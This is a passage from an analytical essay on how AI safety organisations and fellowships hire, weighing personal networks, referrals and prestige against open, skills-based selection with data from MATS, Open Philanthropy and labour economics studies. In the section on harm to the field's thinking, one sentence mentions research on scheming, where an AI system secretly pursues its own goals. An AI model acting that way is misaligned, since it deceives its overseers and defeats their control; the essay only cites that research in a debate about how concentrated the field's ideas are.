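Three months of unpaid research is easier for a student with savings than for someone with children and a full-time job. Nanda pointed out that even six months spent building skills may not produce anything an employer can easily assess. Skilled people have little to publish if their best work is confidential, as it often is in government or security.

A mentor helps too. Hobbhahn thought a project was much harder to do alone and strongly recommended applying to MATS or similar programmes, as he had done even after doing independent research. A published paper can have a lot of support behind it. Anthropic fellows, for example, work for four months on ideas proposed by Anthropic researchers, with close mentoring and about $15,000 a month for computing. More than 65% have published work from the fellowship. Someone working alone in the evenings may be just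 as able but will usually have less work to show.

Paid fellowships answer part of this objection. They give people without savings time to produce work, and a programme that selects by work task, as Nanda did, can find capable people who look unimpressive on paper. But fellowships also move much of the hiring decision to the admissions stage, so if employers rely on work done in fellowships, hiring can only be as fair as those admissions.

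### How to tell whether skill really decides

Interviewers can't easily tell a fair hiring process from one that turns away able strangers at the start, because in both the person they hired would seem the best of those they had met. Rejected applicants can't easily tell either. Anthropic, for example, gives no feedback on CVs or interviews, so applicants it rejects don't know whether they lacked skill, wrote a poor CV or were unlucky.

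A commenter on Hutchinson's post suggested letting a random share of rejected applicants through the first screen. This would check the screen if someone graded everyone's work tests without knowing who had passed the screen. If the rejected applicants did nearly as well as those who passed, the screen was mostly picking people for something other than the skill the test measures. If applicants who got through on a referral did worse than the rest, the referral was letting weaker people in.

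To check the later stages, an employer could compare candidates who scored the same on an anonymous work test. If those with a contact on the staff received more offers, connections were influencing decisions beyond what the test measured. The employer might have favoured them, or the contact might have known something true that the test missed. Job performance would help to distinguish these explanations, provided the employer compared the people who had barely qualified for an offer. If it had lowered its standard for friends, the weakest connected hires should do worse than the weakest of the others. Comparing averages could mislead, because a few outstanding people in one group could hide a lower standard.

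Epoch AI and Coefficient Giving already grade work tests anonymously, so they would mainly need to record which candidates had a contact on the staff. An organisation that hires five people a year would take a long time to learn anything this way, so several small organisations would probably have to pool their results.

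## The case that networks and prestige shut out able people

Critics argue that network hiring is unfair to candidates, makes organisations miss out on good staff, and narrows the field's thinking. An employer could have one of these problems without the others. A non-profit that always hired the most able of its founders' friends would be unfair to strangers but might still do excellent work. Even a team picked by anonymous exam might all think alike.

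### Unfairness to people without connections

Of two equally able candidates, one who knows somebody on the staff has a better chance of getting the job than one who doesn't. Critics object most when the connection has nothing to do with work. In 2022, an effective altruist writing mainly about the part of the movement concerned with human extinction asked how many physicists live in a group house with the person who evaluates their grants. The writer thought such arrangements were common among staff of effective altruist organisations.

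Transformer traces one chain of connections. METR began as a project of the Alignment Research Center, a research non-profit whose founder went on to lead safety work at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The founder is married to a senior AI adviser at Coefficient Giving, which had put more than $205 million into work on advanced AI since January 2024. The people Transformer interviewed generally thought that everyone involved handled such conflicts in good faith, but a rejected applicant has no way to check this.

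People can also disadvantage others without meaning to. *Do Job Networks Disadvantage Women?* (Beaman, Keleher and Magruder, 2016) reports an experiment in Malawi with a research organisation that was recruiting survey interviewers. In 2011, 816 people answered its posters and took half a day of tests. Before leaving, each received a letter offering a fee for referring a friend or relative. The researchers randomly varied whether the letter requested a man, a woman, or either.

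Women made up 38% of the applicants but only 30% of the people referred by applicants with a free choice. Men caused the gap by referring another man 77% of the time, although men were 62% of applicants. Women referred women 43% of the time, which was not statistically different from women's share of applicants. The men did know suitable women, since those told to refer a woman found one as often as those told to refer a man found a man, and the women they referred were about as likely to pass the tests.

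Some letters offered a bonus if the person referred did well. Men who could refer either men or women still chose women only 21% of the time when offered the bonus, compared with 23% when offered a flat fee. When men could refer only men, the bonus raised the pass rate of the people they referred by about 20 percentage points, but it didn't raise the pass rate of women referred by men. Beaman and colleagues suggest the men may have had a clearer idea of how good their male friends were. If so, a referrer's inside knowledge, which is the main argument for using referrals, may be less useful when the candidate is unlike the referrer.

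The experiment has limits. The referrers were applicants, who might not have wanted strong competition, and only 220 referrals came from people with a free choice. Women in Malawi are also less likely than men to finish secondary school. But people outside Malawi also tend to know and recommend others like themselves, and not only in sex. Sociologists call this homophily. In AI safety, people might recommend others who share their university, city or opinions.

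The best reply to the charge of unfairness is that a safety organisation exists to reduce risk, not to share out jobs evenly. If a referral contains true information, an employer who ignores it will hire worse people. The economist Ian Schmutte, in the University of Georgia's *It matters who you know*, accepts that employers learn things from referrals that they can't find out otherwise, such as whether someone will fit in with a team. He adds that social networks often follow long-standing divisions of class and race, so referrals can make hiring both more efficient and more unequal.

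This reply justifies relying on a former colleague's account of someone's work, but not giving a friend's friend an interview that a stranger with the same CV would not get. The Malawi results also suggest an easy remedy, since the men referred capable women when asked to.

### How prestige works as a filter

The sociologist Lauren Rivera studied how elite investment banks, law firms and consultancies in the United States chose new graduates. Between 2006 and 2008 she interviewed 120 people involved in hiring, 40 from each industry, and asked those who screened CVs to talk through a set of invented ones. She also spent nine months as an unpaid intern in one firm's recruiting department. She could not watch the interviews, but she questioned the interviewers afterwards and sat in on the meetings where the firm chose candidates.

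Elite firms drew up a list of prestigious universities and did most of their recruiting on those campuses, which largely closed the competition to everyone else. Staff then read the CVs on trains and in taxis, often late at night. In extracts quoted in *How Elite Firms Hire* (Caplan, 2011), they reported spending ten seconds to four minutes on each CV, and only about 15% looked at cover letters. Most firms had no standard scoring system, so readers looked for whatever they personally believed in. About a third ignored the prestige of a candidate's university. Readers who had attended a top university were more likely to screen on it.

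The evaluators in *Ivies, Extracurriculars, and Exclusion* (Rivera 2011) valued admission to an elite university, whatever the candidate did afterwards. They did not think these universities taught anything useful for the job, and some found the teaching "too abstract" or even "useless". Some also took a place at a lesser-known university as a sign of poor judgement, although not every candidate had been free to choose.

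*Hiring as Cultural Matching* (Rivera, 2012) found that more than half of evaluators ranked "fit" as the most important criterion at the interview stage, above analytical thinking and communication. About four-fifths asked themselves some version of whether they would like to be stuck in an airport with the candidate, which is close to the Sunday-in-the-office test that Altman passes on to founders. At the firm Rivera observed, one manager admitted that a candidate had done well on the business problem but found him too intellectual because he liked 18th-century literature and avant-garde film, and the firm didn't invite him back. A recruiter at a law firm that saw itself as scrappy rejected an invented candidate who played lacrosse and squash, while a recruiter at a grander bank picked the same candidate because of the lacrosse.

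AI safety employers differ in some important ways from the firms Rivera studied. Many set work tests, and their technical jobs are hard, whereas Rivera's evaluators often described their own work as "not rocket science" and felt free to choose people they liked. Rivera warns that culture may have mattered more in her study because she picked an industry where applicants already looked similar on paper. She also thought her own Ivy League background might have led people to talk more about high-status pastimes.

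Employers in AI safety could still come to use fellowships the way the firms Rivera studied used universities. According to Transformer, applications to MATS rose roughly twentyfold in three years, and a place is now nearly as hard to win as one at Harvard. A busy hiring manager may treat a place as proof of ability and rely on MATS's admissions instead of assessing the fellow directly, by reading their research or calling their mentor.

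Defenders of prestige can say that no employer has time to look everywhere. A reader of Caplan's post who had worked at firms like these wrote that recruiters can visit only five or ten campuses, so they choose those where they have a decent chance of finding somebody great. Rivera told Kellogg Insight that hiring for shared values can improve retention and productivity, but that most organisations end up hiring people who share the interviewer's background and interests. Mission commitment is a shared value in her sense, so a safety organisation has a good reason to look for it.

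### When the field loses able people

An employer with plenty of good candidates loses little by overlooking one, as with the hiring manager who routinely found 20 apparently qualified people in a round. The argument that employers lose talent by relying on networks and prestige is therefore weakest for junior jobs with hundreds of strong applicants. It is much stronger for senior posts that stay empty for months. These are also the posts for which employers rely most on contacts and for which some effective altruists thought elite selection most useful.

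A small set of interviews with people who run AI safety organisations, mostly in governance and in training new entrants, gives some idea of what organisations lose. At one, staff without an operations background ran operations, and others had to correct their work. At another, researchers became managers out of a sense of duty and learned to manage on the job. A third hired a senior professional who knew nothing about AI safety. That person picked up enough context within weeks and made the organisation much more efficient. This is one success, as recalled by the employer, and someone who had run a small AI safety group doubted that anybody could learn enough so quickly without a lot of individual mentoring.

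An able outsider's chances also depend on whether different employers make the same mistakes. Suppose the outsider applies to ten organisations and has a 30% chance of passing the first screen at each. If the ten judge independently, the chance of passing at least one screen is 97%. If they all rely on the same signal, such as a particular fellowship or the opinion of the same few people, they all make the same decision and the chance stays at 30%. Real employers fall between these two cases, but organisations that recruit from the same programmes and ask each other for names are probably closer to the second than most employers are.

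Each small employer has good reason to be cautious, given the risk of a bad hire, but together they can all turn down the same able candidate for the same reason. The field then loses that person's work, and no single employer notices the loss.

### Harm to the field's thinking

The 2022 writer thought that close ties discourage criticism, because people are slower to notice what is wrong with the views of someone they like and, when they do notice, don't want to be unkind. An employer that relies on trust and assumes all its staff share its values may never build the checks it will need when somebody without those values joins. Newcomers who dislike the community's social style may also conclude that the work isn't for them.

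Transformer argues that something like this has happened to the research, and gives the surge of interest in interpretability as one example. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, called the surge "misguided" and blamed the sentiments of Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers. Academics who study language processing complained that newcomers to interpretability ignored mainstream conferences and so kept rediscovering old methods. Another example is research on scheming, in which an AI system secretly pursues its own goals. Critics compared this research to the ape-language studies of 50 years ago, in which researchers read too much into the animals' behavior. They noted that most of the claims about scheming came from "a small set of overlapping authors" who already expected very powerful AI soon.

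David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, wrote in 2023 about why safety researchers outside universities didn't publish in the usual academic venues. One reason they gave him was "All the people I want to talk to are already working with me."

These examples suggest that ideas in the field are concentrated, but they offer little evidence about whether hiring is the cause. Many students may have chosen interpretability because funders paid for it or because they found it fascinating, and in either case an open round would have drawn on the same students. Hendrycks runs a well-known safety organisation, so at least some of the criticism comes from inside the field. Google DeepMind announced that it was reducing some of its interpretability work in the same week that Transformer's article appeared, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the field's views can't change.

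Insiders also defend closeness as efficient. Altair's point that people he already knows are easier to vet also applies to research, because colleagues who share assumptions can start work without first arguing about them. Hobbhahn told Transformer that three months at the frontier of AI is like three years elsewhere, and even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper. But if the shared assumptions are wrong, a team of like-minded people will get further in the wrong direction before anyone objects.

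A safety organisation needs staff who care about AI risk, so it can't be neutral about everything. The 2022 writer agreed that employers may look for belief in their mission, but thought it a mistake to assume that only effective altruists have it. Somebody could support one organisation's work for different reasons and not care about the rest of the movement. An employer that accepted this argument would test for commitment to the mission and be as open as it could to different opinions about how to reduce the risk. Counting staff by sex and race would not show whether it had succeeded. The firms Rivera studied worked hard to attract applicants of different sexes and races, and one hiring manager then boasted of a recruit who had found that they all had "the same personalities".

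The 2022 writer was least sure that effective altruism relies on connections more than other communities do, because they knew of no easy way to compare them. They also had to correct two of their examples, a funder and a job board that turned out to take applications. They were most confident that some level of reliance on connections is harmful, a modest claim that few defenders of networks would dispute, but they admitted that they didn't know whether the movement had passed that level.

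### Will growth solve the problem?

Some people who run AI safety organisations expect the field to draw in older and more varied staff as it grows. Others think that referral networks keep bringing in people similar to those already in the field. A simple model shows what each side has to assume.

Suppose 80% of an organisation's staff belong to one group, such as people who came through effective altruism, but only 50% of suitable applicants do. The organisation makes 60% of its hires by referral and the rest from open applications. If referred hires mirror the existing staff and the others mirror the applicants, the group's share of the first new hires is 0.6 × 80% + 0.4 × 50% = 68%. Each new batch therefore slightly lowers the group's share of staff, until hires and staff have the same make-up. If *s* is the group's share, this happens when *s* = 0.6*s* + 0.2, which gives 50%. In this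 case, the optimists are right that the staff will eventually resemble the applicants.

If referrals overall go to the majority group 15 percentage points more often than its share of staff, the equation becomes *s* = 0.6(*s* + 0.15) + 0.2, and the majority's share settles at 72.5%. Further growth doesn't lower it. This result depends, however, on who does the favouring.

| Who favours whom, by 15 points | Majority's share of first new hires | Majority's share in the long run |
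|---|---|---|
| Nobody favours anyone | 68% | 50% |
| Each group favours its own members | 73% | 50% |
| Only the majority favours its own members | 75% | 65% |
| Everyone favours the majority | 77% | 72.5% |

If both groups favour their own members equally, the two biases cancel out when the groups are the same size. The Malawi results look most like the third row, because men favoured men by 15 points and women showed almost no preference. The figure reaches 72.5% only if members of the minority also recommend people from the majority, which they might do if most of the well-known people in the field belong to the majority.

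Even if the optimists are right, change would take a long time. Suppose an organisation starts with 20 people, nobody leaves, and the people referred have the same makeup as the current staff. It would have to grow to roughly 1,800 people, more than the whole field employed in 2025, before the majority's share fell to 55%. If it hired only from open applications, 120 people would be enough. An organisation that stayed the same size and replaced a fifth of its staff each year would reach 55% in about 21 years with referrals and eight without them.

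Evidence from Brazil is consistent with this. Miller and Schmutte (2023), in *The Dynamic Effects of Co-Racial Hiring*, followed about 3.2 million new firms between 2003 and 2017. Within the same occupation and local labour market, early hires at white-founded firms were about 30% less likely to be nonwhite than those at nonwhite-founded firms. The gap shrank to 4% after 400 hires, but few firms hired that many people. About 84% made fewer than 50 hires over the whole period, and fewer than 2% made 250 or more.

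Miller and Schmutte couldn't observe referrals directly, so they compared people who had once worked alongside a firm's current employee with people who had held the same job at a slightly different time and just missed that employee. Overlapping made a person more likely to join the firm, and the effect was much larger when the two were of the same race. They conclude that referrals explain at least part of the pattern. HR departments don't seem to explain it, since the pattern was similar in firms with and without HR staff.

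Most AI safety organisations have made far fewer than 400 hires. The field can also grow by adding new organisations, each of which starts again by hiring from its founders' contacts. A field of 50 small non-profits could therefore double in size and remain much less mixed than one large employer with the same number of hires.

The model also assumes that all employees are equally likely to make referrals. *Missing Links* (Rubineau and Fernandez, 2013) cites a study of a bank's call centre in which employees hired through a referral were about four times as likely to refer someone as those who weren't. If the majority group gets more of its jobs by referral, this difference will further entrench its majority. But the paper also shows, with mathematical and computer models, that an under-represented group can cancel most or all of the imbalance if it makes more referrals than the majority.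 Employers have some control over this, because they decide whom to ask for referrals.

Outsiders who hear that only insiders get interviews may stop applying. Most applicants would then be insiders, and so would most staff. Courses and wider advertising, however, encourage outsiders to apply.

An employer that doesn't want to wait for growth can make fewer of its hires by referral. In the worst row of the table, cutting referrals from 60% of hires to 30% lowers the majority's long-run share from 72.5% to about 56%, even if everyone keeps favouring the majority as much as before.

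## How much hiring runs through personal connections

The 60% referral share in that model was an assumption. No AI safety organisation appears to have published a recent breakdown of how its staff found their jobs. The most detailed count is eight years old and covers one hiring round at Open Philanthropy, the funder now called Coefficient Giving.

### Open Philanthropy's 2018 round

In February 2018, Open Philanthropy advertised for "generalist" research analysts to study many different questions about where to give money. According to *Reflections on Our 2018 Generalist Research Analyst Recruiting* (Muehlhauser, 2019), staff posted the advert on the funder's website, promoted the jobs on the 80,000 Hours podcast, emailed university departments and mailing lists, and wrote to promising people individually. Applicants faced a CV screen, three paid work tests done remotely, an interview and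 usually a three-month trial in person. Open Philanthropy invited 17 people to the trial and 12 took part. It hired four of them, plus one person whose work tests were so good that they skipped the trial.

Muehlhauser then counted how the strongest candidates had reached the advert.

| Group | Came through several sources in the funder's existing networks | Might not have applied without its encouragement |
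|---|---|---|
| 58 best performers on the work tests | 90% | 26% |
| 17 people invited to the trial | at least 10 | 7 |
| 5 people hired | at least 2 | 3 |

None of the 58 came through "cold" outreach to people outside those networks. The network share seems to fall from 90% to 40% as the groups get smaller, but the last two figures are minimums. Only about six of the 58 did not come through several network sources, and even they may have come through one. If all 17 trial invitees were among the 58, at least 11 of them came through several network sources.

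The last column rests on Muehlhauser's judgement. It includes anyone who seemed to have at least a 25% chance of not applying without encouragement, which was about 15 of the 58. If the chance was exactly 25% for each of them, encouragement brought in only about four. But three of the five people hired were in this group, so personal encouragement may have affected who got some of the jobs.

Open Philanthropy's graders marked the work tests without knowing whose they were, so they couldn't get a friend into the top 58 by marking generously. But blind grading couldn't remove advantages that candidates had gained earlier, when staff chose whom to encourage and whose CVs to pass.

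It also couldn't hide what a candidate had read. One test simulated evaluating a possible grant, and Muehlhauser thought it "may have unduly rewarded past familiarity with particular ideas". The staff had expected this problem but had no time to develop a better test. They thought the other tests, adapted from ones used by the charity evaluator GiveWell, were fairer but less like the job.

The most important missing number is the share of all applicants who came through the same networks. Without it, the 90% figure is compatible with very different conclusions.

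| If this share of all applicants came through several network sources | then their chance of reaching the top 58, compared with other applicants, was |
|---|---|
| 50% | 9 times as high |
| 75% | 3 times as high |
| 90% | the same |
| 95% | about half as high |

Muehlhauser reported that about 40% of all applicants would have needed a visa to work in the United States, compared with 30% of the top 58. For personal networks, only the figure for the top 58 is available.

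Coming through a network also didn't necessarily mean knowing anyone. Muehlhauser doesn't define the funder's networks, and a podcast listener who later saw the advert on a mailing list might count as having two network sources. The 90% is therefore better evidence of how news of the job spread than of how many candidates had friends on the staff.

The top 58 may not have been the people who would have done the job best. The funder usually couldn't tell who suited the work until about two months into the trial. Muehlhauser suspected that several candidates it turned away could have excelled there.

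### A fellowship that published both halves

ERA, then short for the Existential Risk Alliance, compared how applicants and accepted fellows had heard of its 2023 summer research fellowship. It received 631 applications, a little under half of them for AI topics, and accepted 31 people. Applicants had most commonly heard of the fellowship through personal connections and effective altruist sources. But each source's share of the fellows was close to its share of the applications, so people who had heard through a personal connection were accepted at about the same rate as everyone else.

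With only 31 fellows, only a large difference in success rates between sources would have been visible. A source that supplied 30% of applications could easily have received anywhere from six to 13 of the places by chance. A summer fellowship for young researchers is also very different from a senior job. Still, ERA's figures show how a network can supply many of the successful candidates simply because it supplies many of the applicants.

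### Operations and management jobs in 2026

In 2026, two people who were trying to move into AI safety from careers in business operations and technology published what they had learned from staff who run organisations in the field. They had approached about 20 organisations and heard back from 12. By publication, they had completed seven interviews, two of them with the same person, and received one written reply.

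Four participants said they most often hired for operations and management through personal connections, and all but one of the others implied the same. Some had approached a person they already knew, while others had followed a departing colleague's recommendation or hired someone they had met at a conference. Several had tried open rounds, which often brought in few applicants or people without enough context. By contrast, one special-projects post drew 670 applications, so the appeal of an open round may depend heavily on the job and on how well known the employer is.

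The interviewers called their findings directional, and there are good reasons to be cautious. They had struggled to enter the field themselves and began by assuming that the way in was narrow. Few participants came from technical organisations. Nobody counted hires, so an employer's most common hiring channel might account for 40% of its staff or 95%.

A referral had recently filled an operations gap at one participant's small research organisation, so the participant didn't regard operations hiring as a serious problem. An employer that can fill gaps through referrals has little reason to notice that people without connections can't get hired.

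### Jobs that employers don't advertise

Someone who advises professionals on entering AI safety has guessed that people get 30–50% of paid jobs in the movement without a traditional open hiring round. The guess covers closed rounds, volunteers who become employees and small contracts that grow into jobs. It also includes people who raise money for their own projects, who must convince a funder but aren't hired in the usual sense.

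A commenter who introduces experienced lobbyists to organisations in the movement guessed that the share was more than 80% for senior hires and about 20% for junior ones. This guess agrees with the other person's if senior people make up between a sixth and a half of all hires. That is plausible, but neither person had counted hires, and both work closely with people who need introductions.

Advertised jobs allow a rough check on how much senior hiring happens without adverts. AIS Hiring Snapshot's *The entry-level cliff in AI safety hiring* (2026) covers 69 jobs that eight organisations were advertising on 17 June 2026. About 32 had an explicitly senior title, and only about four were open to people early in their careers. If these employers made 80% of their senior hires without an advert, they would have to hire another 128 senior people, or 16 each, in the time it took to fill those 32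 posts. That seems too many. But the snapshot includes only organisations with public job feeds that a program can read, and these may advertise more than others do. The paper also asserts, without giving data, that much senior hiring never reaches a public listing.

Subtracting adverts from hires can't give the unadvertised share of hires, because the available counts don't cover the same employers. *What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI* covers AI safety and security adverts on the 80,000 Hours job board over the three years to March 2026. They averaged about 1,200 a year, which is more than the number of people the September 2025 count found in the whole field, so many of the adverts must have come from employers outside that count, been repeats, or led to no hire.

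An advertised job can also go to someone with connections, as the 2018 round showed. A single team may hire one person through a connection and others through a blind test. *Learnings from starting an AI safety research team* (Draganov and Robertson, 2026) describes how Arcadia Impact, a London non-profit, built a group of eight. Draganov was a fellow at LASR Labs, a programme Arcadia runs, when Arcadia asked him to help with a funding application. His role grew until he was leading the research. To choose the researchers, the team then paid 50 applicants about $200 each to write a research proposal in four hours, and graded the proposals anonymously. Draganov thought the team could have judged research ability about as well from the test and references alone as from the whole process.

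The closest thing to a recent source-of-hire figure comes from the headhunters at 80,000 Hours, who report that half of hires weren't in their database. The figure doesn't show whether those people had answered an advert or were friends of the employer. Public advertising still produces usable candidates. In 80,000 Hours' *Half-year update* for late 2025, employers gave its job board a median rating of 8 out of 10 as a source of applications, the same as in 2024, although the number of weaker candidates had grown.

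### Fellowships as a way to acquire a network

People who don't know anyone in the field can make contacts through a fellowship. In 2024, MATS surveyed people who had taken part in its first four programmes, between winter 2021–22 and summer 2023, and 72 of them (46%) answered. Of these, 63% had met a research collaborator through MATS and 54% had met a mentor or adviser, while 15% had made none of the connections the survey asked about.

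Of the respondents, 49% were working or interning in alignment or control, and another 29% were doing alignment research independently. Fifty-four percent had applied for a job and got past the first interviews, and most of those who gave details had accepted an offer. When asked how MATS had helped them in these applications, 49% mentioned research or technical skills, 38% mentioned a record that employers could recognise, and only 8% thought it had made no difference. But 39% of respondents said they would still benefit from job recommendations, so the fellowship hadn't given everyone the contacts they needed.

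In a later survey, from the third quarter of 2025, MATS asked alumni how the programme had helped them. Respondents mentioned greater skill 32 times, a stronger CV 30 times, professional connections 24 times and a mentor's reference 21 times. They could presumably choose more than one answer, so we can't tell how many owed their progress mainly to contacts. Both surveys probably overstate the programme's success, because alumni who have done well are more likely to reply.

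Many people now enter the field through fellowships. MATS had 527 alumni by spring 2026. If the 75% placement rate for those who finished before 2026 holds for all of them, about 395 now work in the field. As a rough comparison, that is equal to more than a third of the 1,100 full-time workers counted in September 2025. Probably no other single programme has brought so many people into the same network.

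Other fellowships lead to jobs at similar rates. More than 80% of the first cohort of Astra, which pairs fellows with senior mentors, now work full-time in AI safety, according to Constellation's *Astra Fellowship Empirical Stream*. Anthropic made full-time offers to between 25% and 50% of the fellows in its earlier cohorts. When 80,000 Hours asked leaders in the field how people could best gain skills, the leaders mentioned BlueDot's courses most often, followed by five fellowships, run by Talos, MATS, GovAI, ERA and Pivotal.

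Placement rates don't measure how many fellows would have found work anyway. Programmes that reject nearly all applicants pick people employers would probably have liked even without the fellowship.

### Who gets through the gate

Fellowships can be as selective as jobs. Pivotal, which runs a nine-week programme in London, usually accepts about 3% of applicants. It pays $1,000 to anyone who recommends someone it later accepts. SPAR, which runs remote, part-time research projects, is easier to get into. In autumn 2025, it accepted 13% of people who applied to one or two projects and 33% of those who applied to six to ten.

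The best evidence on whether contacts help people get into a fellowship comes from an unsigned analysis that appears to be internal work by MATS (2026). It follows the 2,203 applicants to the summer 2026 programme. Language models screened and scored applications in the first two stages, according to MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* That left 804 people for mentors to consider. Mentors ranked 189 of them, and 126 received offers, or 5.7% of all applicants.

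Applicants could name two referees. In MATS's *Do references (and their type) predict ranking?*, mentors ranked 19.6% of applicants with a referee at an AI safety organisation and 7.2% of those without one. Part of that gap arises because the second group includes 412 people with no recorded referees, many of whom had dropped out or failed early. Excluding them raises the 7.2% to 8.9%, but applicants with a referee in the field were still more than twice as likely to be ranked.

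The referee may not have caused the difference, because somebody with a former supervisor at an AI safety organisation has usually done AI safety research already, and mentors would value that research whoever had supervised it. Among finalists for empirical research, having an inside referee only weakly predicted whether mentors ranked someone. Given one finalist whom mentors ranked and one whom they didn't, choosing between them on this basis would identify the ranked one about 57% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

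Most successful applicants, 140 of the 189 on the mentors' lists, had no referee from an AI safety organisation. The field looks much more open here than in the 2018 figures, although those 140 may have had other contacts in it. The analysis nevertheless recommends showing mentors more prominently which applicants have an inside referee. This would probably increase those applicants' advantage, because mentors might count the same experience twice, once in the CV and again in the referee's job title.

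Knowing the field's ideas may matter more than having been through its programmes. MATS asked applicants to rank several risks from AI and compared their answers with a reference ranking. MATS's *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* reports that mentors ranked 15.1% of applicants in the fifth that agreed most with the reference, and 3.8% in the fifth that agreed least. How many kinds of AI safety activity applicants had taken part in made almost no difference. Agreement may reflect careful thought about AI risk, but an applicant who thought carefully and reached an unusual conclusion would also score badly.

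Applicants whose referees are unknown can still get offers. *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results* (yeedrag, 2025) records one person's applications to seven programmes. yeedrag's referees were a manager at an insurance company and a professor who had supervised a paper on another subject. Astra and ERA required references and made offers, while MATS rejected yeedrag after a work test. yeedrag wasn't a complete outsider, though, and chose Astra partly to return to Constellation.

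Contacts also saved one of these applications. SPAR first rejected yeedrag from every project. The two mentors who had interviewed yeedrag were surprised and got in touch. There had been a misunderstanding about how selection worked, and yeedrag got a place after talking to the organisers. An applicant whom no mentor had met might never have learned of the mistake.

Five of the 13 programmes on yeedrag's list ask for references, including MATS, Astra and Anthropic's fellowship. Seven don't, and one is unclear. Constellation encourages Astra applicants to name a referee from its own network where they can. MATS and Astra let applicants reuse their references and coding-test score, which saves time but makes a weak reference more likely to count against them twice.

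MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* reports that about a quarter of applicants for the summer 2026 programme had applied before, and that mentors ranked 15.2% of them, compared with 6.2% of first-timers. Presumably, some had improved and many of those with little chance had stopped applying.

Much less is public about where fellows studied or worked. Among the alumni MATS surveyed in 2024, 40% had a bachelor's as their highest degree, 40% a master's and 20% a PhD. MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* gives degree levels for applicants, but neither source lists universities or past employers. No fellowship appears to have published that breakdown, so it isn't possible to tell how many fellows already had prestigious credentials and how many got their first from the fellowship.

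### Whether AI safety is unusual

80,000 Hours estimates that 30–50% of jobs in general come through connections. The guess for unadvertised jobs in the movement is also 30–50%, but the match means little because the two figures measure different things. A person who hears about an advertised job from a friend counts towards the first figure but not the second.

The 90% figure from 2018 is more comparable to the general estimate because it concerns how people heard of a job. It looks far higher, but it covers only the top scorers in one hiring round at one funder, which had promoted the job heavily through its own networks, so it can't represent the field in 2026.

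For a fair comparison, researchers would ask a random sample of AI safety staff, and people at other small, young non-profits, how they first heard of their current job and whether anyone there already knew their work. Small, young non-profits in any field often have no recruiter and little public reputation, so they might rely on their contacts more than the average employer does.

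## Whether referrals and prestigious backgrounds predict good work

If referred people do better work, an organisation full of them may simply be good at hiring, so the share of jobs filled through connections doesn't show whether employers are wrong to hire that way. No AI safety organisation appears to have published a comparison of how well its referred and other staff have done. The evidence comes from other kinds of work, most of it low-paid and routine. Employers can also gain from referrals when referred people work no better than others, because they may stay longer or cost less to recruit.

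### Nine companies' personnel records

*The value of hiring through employee referrals* (Burks, Cowgill and colleagues, 2015) used personnel data from nine large firms. Eight were call-centre or trucking firms, and the ninth was a high-tech company. Referred and non-referred applicants had similar skills on paper, but referred applicants were more likely to get an offer and more likely to accept it.

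Referred workers were about as productive as their non-referred colleagues on most measures, but referred lorry drivers had fewer accidents and referred staff at the high-tech company produced more patents. In the eight less skilled firms, referred workers were also 10–11% less likely to leave. Burks and colleagues also found that referred workers brought in 21% to 39% more profit (cited in Pieper et al.). Most of the extra profit came from lower turnover and cheaper recruiting.

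Burks and colleagues could only compare people the firms had chosen to hire, so their results don't show that a referral carries little information about someone's work. If a firm knows that referrals are a good sign, and so accepts referred applicants with slightly weaker CVs, the strangers it hires will have better CVs. The two groups may then perform equally well even though the referral was informative. Older studies with the same limitation disagree with each other, and papers citing them disagree about what they found. Pieper et al. cite a 1990 study of bank tellers as showing that referred staff performed better, while another paper cites it as showing that they performed worse.

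### An employer that hired everybody

The other paper, *Why the Referential Treatment?* (Pallais and Sands, 2016), avoided the problem by hiring almost everyone who applied. In 2013, the two economists hired experienced workers in the Philippines through oDesk, an online marketplace for remote work, and asked them to name others who would do a good job. They then invited those people and a random sample of other Filipino workers to apply, and hired everyone who asked for $3 an hour or less. They left out anyone who had worked in the same room as their referrer.

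In the main task, 435 people had to visit a website every other day for 12 days and answer questions about a table of flights. Pallais and Sands told some of the referred workers that their referrers would never see how they did. This group still submitted work on 76% of days, 13 percentage points more than workers without a referral. Ninety-five per cent of them applied to continue, compared with 73% of workers without a referral. Neither the workers' CVs nor their earlier work explained the gap. Referred workers were still 17 percentage points more likely to submit on the sixth day than others with the same CV and the same record over the first five.

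Four months later, Pallais and Sands invented a second company and offered the same people another short job. The referred workers again submitted more work, by 11 percentage points. Loyalty to a friend is unlikely to explain this, because the researchers didn't contact the referrers. In the first task, the researchers had also sent some referrers daily reports on the people they had named and hinted that a promotion depended on the results, but this made no clear difference.

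Referrals mostly predicted reliability. On the days when they submitted anything, both groups were about equally accurate. Judging by the published averages, referred workers got about 85% of the flight questions right and the others 86%. In the second job the figures were 48% and 50%. Turning up matters a great deal in data entry, but a research manager also wants to know whether a candidate has good ideas, and this experiment couldn't show that.

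Pallais and Sands then used their data to simulate an employer that hires half the applicants and wants as much work submitted as possible.

| What the employer knows | Referred applicants hired | Other applicants hired | Work submitted by those hired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (hires at random) | 50% | 50% | 71% |
| CVs only | 58% | 39% | 78.5% |
| Who was referred, but no CVs | 85% | 0% | 77.5% |
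| Both | 79% | 9% | 79.1% |

Among all applicants, referred workers submitted 15 points more work than the rest. Among those hired by an employer that knew about both CVs and referrals, the gap was only three points and could have been due to chance. The nine-firm results are therefore consistent with referrals being quite informative.

The table also shows that referrals can add little for an employer that already has CVs. Taking account of them raised the work submitted by 0.6 points and cut a stranger's chance of getting the job from 39% to 9%. A referral was nearly as good as a CV and much quicker to read, but the two together were hardly better than the CV alone. An employer with a higher bar or a harder job might gain more. But even though the simulated employer was perfectly rational and showed no favouritism, it nearly shut strangers out for very little gain.

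### Friends working together

In a third experiment, Pallais and Sands paired workers to write slogans for public service adverts. Each partner had a different instruction, such as using exactly three words, and both had to submit the same slogan. Referred workers managed this 71% of the time with their own referrer and 34% of the time with a referrer they didn't know, which was no better than workers nobody had referred.

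A small research team might benefit in the same way from hiring a member's former collaborator. But that benefit depends on the two working together, so the organisation loses it if either leaves or moves to another project. Two strangers might also catch up after working together for a few months, and a brief slogan-writing task couldn't show whether they would.

### Whose referrals are worth having

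On oDesk, people referred by the worst-performing fifth of referrers did worse than people without referrals. People whose referrers knew them well tended to do better than their CVs suggested.

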